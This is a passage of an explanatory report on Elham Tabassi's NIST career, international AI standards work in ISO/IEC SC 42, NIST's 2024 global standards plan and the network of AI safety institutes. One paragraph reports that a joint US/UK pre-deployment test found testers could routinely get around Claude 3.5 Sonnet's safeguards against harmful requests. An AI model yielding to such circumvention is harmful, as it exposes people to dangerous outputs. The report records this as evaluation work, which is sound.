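# Elham Tabassi, international AI standards and the network of AI safety institutes

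## Tabassi, NIST and international AI standards up to 2023

Elham Tabassi is an electrical engineer who worked for more than 25 years at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement laboratory. She led its artificial intelligence (AI) programme and was the first federal coordinator for AI standards. Her work there was connected to two international efforts. Experts from several dozen countries have been writing common standards for AI, mainly in a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Later, government institutes for AI safety set out to test models together.

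### What a standard is and who writes it

A standard, in this sense, is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Its drafters reach consensus on it, and a recognised body approves it. It may, for example, define a technical term or describe how to measure a classifier's performance.

Most standards are voluntary. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) defends this on the grounds that voluntary standards can change faster as the technology changes and that firms can adapt them to their own circumstances. But a voluntary standard has no effect if nobody finds it useful. Few standards bodies track whether their standards are used, and sales or downloads are a poor measure of use.

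Regulators rely on standards because laws tend to state aims and leave the details open. The European Union has the most formal arrangement. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two associations of European standards bodies, to write "harmonised standards" in support of a particular law. A company that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, so the standards are formally voluntary, but following them is the recommended route in practice. In 2016 the European Court of Justice ruled that such standards form part of EU law. For the EU's AI Act, the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and robustness, due by April 2025. By June 2024 the responsible committee had adopted some ISO/IEC standards but had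 published none of its own.

In the United States, hundreds of mostly private organisations develop standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the country at ISO and IEC and sets out the national strategy with government and industry. Federal employees sit on the drafting committees with people from companies and universities, as one interest among many. According to NIST, the US government leaves far more of the technical content to the private sector than the EU or China does, and other governments may pay for national delegations or tell stakeholders which standards to develop.

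This is the US government's own account of its rivals, and it slightly favors the United States. The European system combines an official request with drafting by standards bodies, which falls short of state control. American practice has its own imbalance. People NIST consulted said that most participants in AI standards bodies came from industry, especially large technology companies, and that few represented civil society or poorer countries. The US government has also cared about the content of standards, and the executive order behind its first AI standards plan called for technical standards to reflect federal priorities.

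### The committee for AI, SC 42

ISO and IEC work together on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) writes their AI standards. JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 at a 2017 plenary in Vladivostok and appointed Wael William Diab, from the United States, as chair. Early in 2018 ANSI, which runs the secretariat, advertised for American experts in *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing that April and added societal concerns to its programme there, after comments from ISO's management board. According to ISO, Diab's term runs to the end of 2027.

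SC 42's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Participating members vote, and observing members follow the work. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards. By September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee had 49 participating members, 26 observers and over 800 individual experts, with 40 published projects and another 61 under way. Five working groups do much of the drafting. Irish convenors lead the groups on foundational standards and on trustworthiness. The group on data has an American convenor, the group on use cases a Japanese one, and the group on computational methods a Chinese one. Joint groups with other committees cover health, functional safety, finance and similar fields.

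The US side helps plan and run the committee through the chair and secretariat, but it cannot dictate the text, because national bodies decide by ballot and resolution. Consensus does not require everyone to agree. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported a nine-month extension for a taxonomy of AI methods over the United Kingdom's objection, which is recorded beneath the decision in the committee's resolutions.

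A standard begins as a proposal, which national bodies vote on. If they approve it, it becomes a work item, and experts in a working group write a working draft. A committee draft is then circulated for comment, followed by a draft international standard for a wider vote. Where needed, there is also a final draft before publication. Technical reports, which survey a subject without setting requirements, can take less time.

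ISO/IEC 42001, for example, took just over four years from the first step to publication. This management-system standard sets out the policies, responsibilities and reviews that an organisation should have for its AI work, and an auditor can certify the organisation against it. According to the plenary record of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee formed an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. The taxonomy that needed extra time went to its first ballot after a meeting in April 2023 and now has a target date of April 2027.

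### Tabassi's route into AI standards

Tabassi came to AI from biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their bodies. Born and raised in Iran, she moved to the United States for graduate study in 1994 and joined NIST in 1999. TIME reported in a 2023 profile that she was the principal architect of NIST Fingerprint Image Quality, which scores the quality of fingerprint images. Poor images make wrong matches more likely, so operators can use the scores to decide when to retake a print. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security used the measure, and it became an international standard. Her design of this measure is the clearest evidence of her personal contribution to a standard.

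Her role in SC 42 is less clear. *Elham Tabassi*, her profile at Brookings, the think tank she later joined, lists her as a member of SC 42 and of the sister committee on biometrics. Membership could mean anything from drafting regularly to only reading the papers. ISO/IEC JTC 1 did not include her among the present and former officers it named in late 2024, and nothing in that record connects her with drafting a particular AI standard.

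Tabassi's best-known work is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which came from NIST rather than a standards body. In a defence act for fiscal year 2021, Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Tabassi led the work and was the framework's lead author. NIST issued a concept paper in December 2021, took comments on two drafts in 2022 and released the framework in January 2023. It groups the outcomes an organisation should aim for under four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities; Map covers the setting in which a system will operate and whom it may affect; Measure covers testing; and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found. Tabassi told TIME that measuring the framework's effectiveness mattered to her personally, and that the use of a voluntary tool is very difficult to measure.

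### The coordinator and the absent agencies

Executive Order 13859 called for a plan for the federal government's role in AI standards, and NIST issued it on 9 August 2019. The plan recommended that the government improve knowledge and coordination of AI standards across agencies, fund research on how to build trustworthiness into standards, expand partnerships with the private sector, and engage abroad in support of US economic and security interests.

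NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated 1 March 2022, describes what came of the first recommendation. An interagency subcommittee on machine learning and AI created the post of US Government AI Standards Coordinator and appointed Tabassi, then chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The coordinator gathers and shares agencies' needs, plans and terminology, and analyses whether the standards under development will serve the government. An AI Standards Coordination Working Group followed in April 2021, with members from across agencies, to encourage participation and coordinate government positions on drafts.

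These duties were to persuade and inform, and they did not put Tabassi in charge of the American vote in SC 42. The US technical advisory group for that committee belongs to INCITS, an American standards organisation for information technology, and John Calhoon of Microsoft headed the US delegation in 2024. This arrangement, with a federal coordinator and a delegation led by an industry employee, fits the American model described above.

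Tabassi's office also sent agencies a questionnaire. Nearly all of them answered that AI mattered to their operations or missions, but their direct participation in AI standards work was "minimal". Some agencies saw value in doing more but lacked the resources, and respondents consistently said that they would need support from senior leaders. NIST summarised the answers without counting agencies or people, so later progress cannot be measured against them. If agencies stay away, they have less influence than the phrase "one participant among many" suggests, and companies have more.

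### Matching the framework to the standard

By 2023 organisations faced two documents on much the same subject, NIST's AI RMF and the forthcoming ISO/IEC 42001. NIST offers a crosswalk between them, a table with outcomes from the AI RMF on the left and the related clauses of the ISO/IEC text on the right. It helps firms that use both documents avoid doing the same work twice.

Under Govern 1.5, for example, an organisation should plan the monitoring and periodic review of its risk management, define who is responsible, and decide how often the review takes place. The row matches this outcome with clauses 8.2 (AI risk assessment), 8.3 (AI risk treatment) and 8.4 (AI system impact assessment), since assessing and treating risks is the process that the organisation would have to review. A company with records under those three clauses can start there when looking for evidence that it meets Govern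 1.5.

The Govern 1.5 row shows that whoever compiled the table saw an overlap of subject, but it doesn't show that satisfying the three clauses is enough to achieve the outcome. The same three clauses also appear opposite Map 3.2, which covers something quite different, examining the potential costs of AI errors. Clause 5.3, on roles and responsibilities, is missing from the Govern 1.5 row even though that outcome includes defining responsibilities. It is listed under Govern 2.1 instead. The rows give clause numbers and headings but don't explain the matches or rate how close they are.

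The crosswalk also contains obvious errors, such as giving clause B.2.2 the heading "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. NIST worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so a careful user has to check each clause against the published standard. Even a flawless crosswalk would only compare one set of organisational requirements with another, which would not show whether a given AI system is safe.

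Tabassi's public part in the crosswalk was modest at first. The agenda for a workshop on 28 September 2023 (INCITS/NIST, 2023) lists her only for the welcome, with two others, and lists Kim Lucy of Microsoft for the overview of the crosswalk and the worked example from Govern. Tabassi had a larger role on 3 June 2024. The programme in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 03 and 04 June* pairs her with Calhoon for a talk on the crosswalk and the US AI Safety Institute, where she was by then chief technology officer. Neither document names her as the crosswalk's author.

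### Her case for measurement

During these years Tabassi argued publicly that sound standards depend on sound measurement. Tabassi (2022), in *Trustworthy AI*, told a House subcommittee that each characteristic of a trustworthy system, such as security, privacy or fairness, requires its own measurements and evaluations. She said accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy a system, because fewer errors are tolerable in uses where they can do more harm. She told TIME, for example, that face recognition poses a different level of risk when it unlocks a phone than when the police use it.

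She returned to the theme before two House subcommittees on 18 October 2023. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Tabassi (2023) pointed to NIST's record of evaluations, which goes back to fingerprint systems in the 1960s, and argued that such evaluations give researchers a shared method and provide a basis for standards. She also cited NIST's long-running tests of text search. A 2010 NIST study estimated that without these tests, American internet users would have spent an extra 3.5 billion hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009. This figure deserves some caution, because NIST was assessing its own programme and relying on a hypothetical decade without the tests.

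Tabassi made the legal side of the argument most clearly in a May 2024 interview, *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024). She observed that laws say AI must be safe or must not discriminate, but do not explain what the words mean or how to test for them. Without standards that answer those questions, courts would have to decide them. She also described how measurement helps developers. Early face recognition failed when a person was not looking straight at the camera, and once tests had measured the failure, engineers knew what to work on.

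The argument is persuasive for biometrics, where two fingerprints either come from the same finger or do not. Much of what people want from AI cannot be checked against a correct answer in this way. Tabassi told Congress that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may shift with the use. Somebody has to choose a meaning of "fair" before anyone can measure it, and that choice cannot be settled by better measurement. She also acknowledged to Haddad that the technology was moving much faster than evaluation, standards or policy could, and she proposed publishing imperfect answers and revising them. That approach suits guidelines such as the AI RMF better than it suits a committee that needs four years to produce a standard.

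Most of SC 42's work concerned concepts and governance. By NIST's count in June 2024, only 3 of its 28 published projects and 4 of the 33 in progress focused on measurement, and none dealt with measuring the effects of deployed AI systems on society. A company could therefore be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for how it manages AI, although the committee had not yet agreed on how to test most of the qualities the company was supposed to manage.

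## The 2024 Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards and its results

In July 2024, NIST issued *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5), which discusses the shortage of standards for testing AI. NIST's catalogue lists the authors as Jesse Dunietz, Tabassi, Mark Latonero and Kamie Roberts, in that order. The document itself has no byline, and it is unclear which parts Tabassi wrote.

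### From the executive order to the final text

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to establish a plan for promoting and developing AI standards with other countries. The order suggested work on terminology, data handling, trustworthiness and verification, and risk management. The Secretary had to report to the President on priority actions taken under the plan within 180 days of establishing it.

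NIST asked for information in December 2023 and received more than 65 comments on AI standards. It held listening sessions with governments, companies, academics and civil society, then released a draft on 29 April 2024. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) gave the public until 2 June to respond, and NIST received 57 comments. NIST's list of commenters includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Mastercard, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the campaign group Control AI, and the attorney general of Tennessee with 13 states. NIST published the final text on 26 July, the order's deadline.

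In the plan, NIST addresses companies, universities and civil society as well as the government. It wants their work abroad to lead to four outcomes:

- AI standards that are scientifically sound and that organisations can easily obtain and adopt
- standards that reflect the needs and views of people around the world
- an open and transparent process based on consensus
- stronger relationships between the countries and experts involved

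NIST wants standards to be performance-based where possible. Such standards set a result and let each organisation decide how to reach it. One on bias might limit the difference in error rates between groups of people, but nobody could apply it without an agreed way to measure that difference. NIST acknowledges this problem and says that risk management frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and its own AI RMF, are especially important while such measures are missing.

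### Too early or too late

The plan's central argument is that standards can come too early or too late. NIST warns that if experts draft a standard before research has given them enough understanding, it may be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. Companies will probably ignore such a standard if it is voluntary. If they adopt it, or a law forces them to, it can hold back innovation and bring little benefit. A standard that arrives after the technology has moved on is no use either. By then, the leading companies may have built their products and infrastructure around their own methods, and the market may not accept anything else.

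AI develops so fast that the time between too early and too late to set a standard may be very short. NIST's partial remedy is to publish guidelines and technical reports first. These are less prescriptive and require less thorough agreement, so experts can finish them sooner, and a standards body can build on them later.

This is sensible, but NIST has no test for when the science is good enough, and it admits that the question needs more thought. Without such a test, a company that dislikes a proposed standard can always call the science immature. Waiting also causes problems when a law has a fixed timetable, as with the standards for the EU's AI Act.

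### Which topics NIST considered ready

NIST sorted possible topics into three tiers, using judgement rather than scores to apply four criteria. It asked whether there was a well-defined and widely recognised need for a standard, whether international involvement would improve the standard or speed its adoption, whether timely delivery would greatly increase its effect, and whether the necessary scientific work existed or could be strengthened.

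The top tier, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", has eight topics:

- terminology
- methods of measurement
- ways to show where digital content came from
- risk management
- security and privacy
- the sharing of information about systems and data
- practices for training data
- plans for responding to incidents

Topics in the middle tier need more scientific work or have to wait for other standards. They include the energy use of AI models, and also conformity assessment, or checking whether an organisation or product meets a standard, which nobody can design before the standard exists. Explainability is in the bottom tier, which requires significant foundational research. Researchers have proposed many techniques for explaining an AI system's decisions, but there is little evidence of which ones help, and for what purpose.

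NIST put a topic in the top tier, "ready", if the science was strong enough for a standard on at least one part of it, so other parts could still be unready. In testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), for example, NIST considered two parts mature: methods that apply to many kinds of test, such as showing that a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure, and practices for evaluating bias. It thought more work might be needed on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave; on evaluating a system's effects on people in realistic settings; on measuring how well safeguards work; and on choosing the best tests for safety risks. Much of what an AI safety institute would want to standardise was in this second group.

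Even the part labelled ready relied partly on unfinished documents. NIST had already published guidance on bias, but for the general methods it cited a standard that SC 42 had not finished and a NIST document, AI 200-2, that was still "to be published". The first public draft of AI 200-2 appeared only in August 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to put together their own assessments, and NIST took comments on it until 6 October.

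NIST counted about one in nine of SC 42's projects as focused on measurement. These covered the performance of classifiers, the robustness of neural networks, data quality, the evaluation of language systems and the benchmarking of quality characteristics. This small share supports NIST's view that there was a gap, but it does not show whether the science was missing or the committee's members preferred to work on governance.

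### Crosswalks and the AI Safety Institute

NIST prefers a shared international standard to a set of national frameworks joined by crosswalks like the one between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. It considers an international standard more durable, acceptable across borders and efficient. Linking every pair among five frameworks would take ten crosswalks, and revising any one framework would mean rechecking four of them. But international standards take much longer to agree on, so NIST expects crosswalks to remain useful in the meantime.

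The plan gives only a small role to the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which NIST had set up after the executive order. NIST recommends that the government discuss standards in its bilateral work on AI policy and research, including the institute's international partnerships. It suggests the State Department, the National Science Foundation and the International Trade Administration as leads for this, but not itself, although the institute was part of NIST. It also gives the institute no drafting task of its own.

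### What the commenters wanted

Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, supported most of the April draft. It wanted industry to keep leading the development of standards and warned standards bodies not to get ahead of the science. Both ideas are in the July text, but its letter may not have changed anything, because it praised them in response to the draft, where they evidently already appeared.

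Business Roundtable urged NIST to stress that working with industry produces standards faster than "top-down" systems run by governments. But in the final plan, published in July, NIST describes formal standardisation as generally a fairly long process and doubts that existing procedures can keep up with AI. Business Roundtable also asked for stricter standards for the uses of AI with the highest risk. The plan lists risk-based management as a priority but does not adopt that proposal. The association went further than NIST on the safety institutes, calling continued contact among them an important tool for global standardisation.

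Linda Moore, president of TechNet, a network of technology executives, said that hostile nations were looking to set international AI standards and that America had to lead in setting the rules. Her argument fits poorly with NIST's view that countries will adopt a standard widely only if they regard it as neutral. Other countries will be harder to convince that standards are neutral if the United States openly treats them as American rules.

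The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, sent NIST its advice in February 2024, before there was a draft. *Comments to NIST on Developing AI Standards and International Engagement*, by Omaar, Prabhakar and Cory, called for stronger American representation in international standards bodies and better coordination with standards attachés, officials who work on standards issues abroad. The final plan recommends expanding existing coordination through the attachés. The think tank also wanted NIST and other agencies to define policy objectives for safety and trust in each field to guide technical standards. NIST asked agencies to share their priorities but did not set such objectives.

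### The report to the President and the 2025 edition

The report to the President was due by 22 January 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). No public copy of the report appears to exist. The order did not require publication, so the Commerce Department may have submitted the report privately before that date, or it may have dropped the work.

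NIST had also promised an implementation plan describing what agencies would do over those 180 days. Its catalogue entry for the July 2024 edition, last updated in April 2026, still refers to the implementation plan in the future tense. Without either document, it is hard to tell how much the agencies did. The tasks in the July 2024 plan included translating important documents, giving staff time to sit on standards committees, and paying for training in partner countries.

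NIST kept the plan after the change of government and issued a new edition in April 2025 with what it called "minor editorial updates". The catalogue lists Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts as the new edition's authors but not Tabassi, and gives no reason for the omission. The 2024 abstract opened with the executive order and ended by promising an implementation plan. The 2025 abstract mentions neither, but it still describes the consultations behind the text.

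The government's stated aims shifted more than the edits suggest. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in standards bodies to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide presentation from March 2026, quotes that instruction but also includes the three tiers from 2024 with much the same examples, so NIST was still using its ranking after the government's aims had changed. Later that year, Craig Schlenoff (2026), who heads NIST's AI research, measurement and standards division, still counted the plan among NIST's initiatives in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST’s AI Initiatives*. Schlenoff said the division's standards work aimed to position the United States "to dominate".

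### Zero Drafts

NIST's most direct attempt to make standards faster is a pilot project called Zero Drafts. According to CADE's *NIST launches AI standards ‘Zero Drafts’ pilot project*, NIST first presented the idea at a symposium in September 2024. The pilot began in March 2025. NIST was responding to complaints that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help write them, which are hard to address together.

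Under the pilot, NIST prepares a thorough draft before a standards body votes on a proposal. It suggests topics and asks the public which to choose and what each should cover. For each topic it selects, it releases a concept paper or outline, collects comments, and writes a first full draft. It revises the draft through further rounds of comments and submits it to a standards body as a proposal for a formal standard. The body can change or reject the draft.

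In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz lists the sources of comments as email, listening sessions that outside groups organise, the federal working group on AI standards, and NIST's AI consortium of companies, universities and non-profits. Commenting in these ways is easier than sitting on a committee for years, and it may bring in people who could never afford to do that. But they have a say only while NIST is writing the draft. Once a standards body takes over, they would have to join the formal process like everyone else.

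NIST offered four topics and chose two, documentation and TEVV. The documentation draft is further along. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) followed ISO and IEC drafting conventions so that a committee there could take it over more easily. NIST released the first full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), on 30 July 2026. It proposes templates for describing datasets and models consistently. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that these could be especially useful to organisations that lack the resources to design their own. The comment period ended on 16 September.

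The original topic could also have included the documentation of whole AI systems, but NIST narrowed it to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the group's argument that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. The group wanted NIST to commit to covering systems later, if not immediately. The objection is fair because people use complete products, and a model's documentation may cover little of the tools and interfaces around it. But a narrower draft is easier to finish, which is the purpose of the pilot.

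The TEVV draft has moved more slowly. NIST released a detailed outline in 2025. Schlenoff's presentation describes both zero drafts as released, but the project page, updated on 30 July 2026, still lists the TEVV document as an outline. The draft will offer a general framework for planning tests but will not cover particular methods, so it will not explain how to test a model for a given danger. This scope matches the 2024 plan's assessment of what was mature.

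NIST took almost 17 months from the start of the pilot to produce its first full draft, and by the end of July 2026 it had not submitted either document to a standards body. If a committee needed about three years, as SC 42 did for ISO/IEC 42001 once the project plan was approved, the documentation standard would appear around 2030. Starting from a near-complete text should shorten the committee stage, but no zero draft has yet gone through that stage.

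### NIST's work in SC 42 in 2026

NIST also contributes to SC 42's regular projects. Its March 2026 presentation lists 14 projects or series there and one on security in a sister committee. The presentation specifies NIST's role in only one case, as editor of a format for reporting AI incidents, so it shows little about how much NIST wrote for the others. Some of the projects, along with the documentation zero draft, continue work on topics that NIST ranked in 2024.

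| Topic | NIST's judgement in July 2024 | Work under way in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for generative AI | Ready | Amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard |
| AI incidents | Partly ready | Format for incident reports, with NIST as editor |
| Documentation of data and models | Ready | Zero draft on documentation |
| Red-teaming | May need more research | Two parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI |
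| Conformity assessment | Has to wait for other standards | ISO/IEC 42007, on schemes for assessing conformity |

Red-teaming is the most interesting row. NIST had ranked the topic as immature and called for more study, but less than two years later SC 42 was working on two documents about it and NIST was contributing. Perhaps the research had advanced enough, or perhaps demand had become too strong to wait.

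About five of the 14 SC 42 entries concern testing or metrics, including reliability and the performance of language systems. In 2024, NIST found a much smaller share, one in nine, across the whole committee. The two figures are not comparable, because NIST chose which projects to join and may well have favoured measurement.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, have exposed a weakness in the plan. In 2024 NIST observed that AI systems, unlike telephones or computer networks, often work without shared interfaces, so AI standards tended to come after the technology. It mentioned standard ways to connect models with other software only as a possible future need. Agents depend on such connections, and companies began building them before any standards body had agreed on rules. Schlenoff reported in 2026 that no consensus standards for agents existed yet, and that governance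 methods designed for older, predictive AI were "brittle" when applied to agents.

In February 2026 NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, protocols that developers write together, and research on security and identity. NIST acknowledges that some of these protocols come from outside the formal standards bodies. If developers settle on them first, SC 42 will have to build on their choices. NIST described this danger of setting standards too late in 2024.

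## The UK agreement and the San Francisco meeting, 2023 to 2024

In late 2023 the British and American governments each set up an institute to test advanced AI models, without waiting for standards on how to do it. Within about a year the two institutes had agreed to work together, jointly examined an unreleased model, and joined a ten-member network.

### Two institutes without legal powers

The UK and US governments announced their institutes in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, launched the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) within her department at the summit. US AISI, its counterpart at NIST, resulted from President Biden's executive order.

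*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the British institute's budget at about £50 million ($65 million) a year, compared with around $10 million for most such bodies. The more established institutes employed some 20 to 30 people each, mostly technical experts.

Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. NIST is not a regulator, and Tabassi told Haddad that it does not certify anything. The institutes therefore depended on companies giving them access voluntarily. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, agreements announced on 29 August 2024 gave US AISI a framework for access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements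 to the two companies, but the announcement mentions no duty to act on the suggestions.

Companies had reasons to cooperate anyway. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), an analysis for the think tank IAPS, suggests that firms based in the two countries were more open to pressure from those governments. Some firms also wanted the American institute to last. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signatories of a letter asking Congress to authorise it in law. Without such a law, a new president could reshape or close it.

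### Tabassi's post at the US institute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Tabassi chief technology officer of US AISI on 7 February 2024, with Elizabeth Kelly as director. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Tabassi was to be responsible for key technical programmes, including research, guidance and the evaluation of large language models. Kelly was to manage the institute and coordinate its work with the rest of the government. She came from the White House, where she had helped write the executive order and worked with allies on AI governance.

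Raimondo added five more leaders to the institute on 16 April. Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety. He was to design and conduct tests of the most advanced models, which overlapped with the duties of Tabassi, who was still chief technology officer. Mark Latonero became head of international engagement. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he was to build partnerships with other countries' institutes and with international standards organisations. Latonero also co-wrote NIST's 2024 standards plan, so he had a formal role in both the institute and NIST's standards work.

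It is unclear when her post ended. Haddad introduced her by that title on 7 May. On 11 June she and Kelly spoke one after the other to NIST's advisory committee. Tabassi appeared as NIST's chief AI adviser and presented its AI Innovation Lab, which handled NIST's AI research, evaluations and standards work (Tabassi, 2024). Kelly presented the institute. Tabassi's appearance as chief AI adviser is weak evidence that she had left US AISI, because she already held that role when Raimondo appointed her. Neither the account of her career in Brookings (2025) nor the list of past positions in her Brookings profile mentions the institute. There appears to be no announcement of her departure from US AISI. She remained at NIST until she moved to Brookings, where she was due to start on 10 March 2025.

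There is also no public record that she took part in the cooperation with the UK or attended the San Francisco meeting. Kelly described the planned meeting and the international network in June. Tabassi's slides on global engagement concerned the AI RMF, which NIST had by then matched with frameworks from Singapore and Japan. In *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*, Locascio (2024) likewise put the meeting under the institute, which she presented as separate from the AI Innovation Lab. The lab had its own lead for international work, Jesse Dunietz, according to NIST's *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust Symposium* (2024). Tabassi may have advised on the technical side of the UK agreement in early 2024, when she was certainly in post, but that is a guess.

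### The memorandum and the joint tests

Raimondo and Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Raimondo, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, described it as the fulfilment of a promise she had made at Bletchley. Donelan's statement in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) sets out what the two governments intended to do:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
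- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research into AI safety
- explore exchanges of staff between the institutes
- share information, as far as national laws and contracts allowed

The joint test was the easiest of these promises to check. The ministers undertook only to "explore" staff exchanges. The condition on sharing information was a real constraint, because a company that lets one institute examine an unreleased model may not want it to share the results. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they expected wide sharing.

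Donelan also told Parliament that the institutes would work together on international standards for AI safety testing. That commitment extended beyond evaluating particular models to an area covered by committees such as SC 42.

In November 2024 the institutes shared preliminary findings from a joint pre-deployment test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TIME reported that they examined its biological and cyber capabilities, its performance on software and development tasks, and the safeguards meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. Both institutes found that testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards, and noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems. The following month they published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model.

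The Claude result shows the limits of voluntary testing. The institutes could report that the safeguards were weak, but only Anthropic could decide what to do about it. That same week Raimondo told the San Francisco meeting, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people", although her institute had no authority to block a release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there that he supported mandatory tests of advanced AI systems, but that governments should be careful how they introduced them.

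### From Seoul to San Francisco

When she signed the UK memorandum, Raimondo said she expected further partnerships to grow into a global network. She launched such a network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its founding document was the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The signatories wanted institutes to complement one another and to reach a "common international understanding" of AI safety. The institutes might coordinate research, share information, develop best practices, and exchange or jointly build evaluations. CSIS pointed out that the statement did not commit the signatories to specific goals or mechanisms.

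The US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. NIST's *FACT SHEET* lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement but took part only through the EU, while Kenya joined after Seoul. Despite the network's name, Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would create an institute. The AI Office, which represented the EU, was the only member body with a regulatory role.

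US AISI became the first chair. The members agreed on four priority areas:

- research on AI safety
- best practices for testing and evaluating models
- common approaches, for example to interpreting test results
- wider inclusion of countries and sharing of information

They left the details of governance and the frequency of meetings for discussion in San Francisco.

The members also issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. They wanted assessments to be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These qualities describe a sound process but don't define how much risk is acceptable. Two governments could follow the same process, agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether a company should release a model. Adan and colleagues had recommended keeping the question of acceptable risk out of the Network because it depends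 more on values than on evidence.

The United States announced a purely national taskforce on the same occasion. US AISI would lead it, working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and other agencies to test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The taskforce's stated purposes included maintaining American leadership and keeping adversaries from misusing American technology. US AISI was therefore chairing an international forum for shared science while leading work that it would often have to keep secret from the other members.

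### Why three institutes got different scores

For the meeting, the Network prepared a small experiment on the process of testing models. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with openly available weights. With this test, the UK and US also kept the promise in their memorandum to carry out a joint exercise on a publicly accessible model.

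The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes tests meant to compare methods. The teams did not expect to learn anything new about the model's safety. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and acknowledged that at least two were probably too easy for current models. They met weekly, recorded their settings, and ran tests on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

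| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 percentage points apart. After exchanging code and reading the model's answers together, the teams traced the difference to limits on response length and to parsing, the step in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the limit cuts off a response too early, or the software extracts the wrong number, a correct solution counts as a mistake.

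Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the corrections, so about six in ten of its original mistakes came from the test setup rather than the model's ability. The Network described the new results as aligned, although the British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, more than the two teams' reported margins of error (0.6 and 0.5 points) combined. The British team apparently used different worked examples, which may explain some of the gap.

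The reading test includes questions that the given passage cannot answer, to see whether the model admits this or makes something up. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gave. If the right answer is "tenth century" and the model answers "early tenth century", two of its three words match, so precision is 2/3. It has given the whole answer, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

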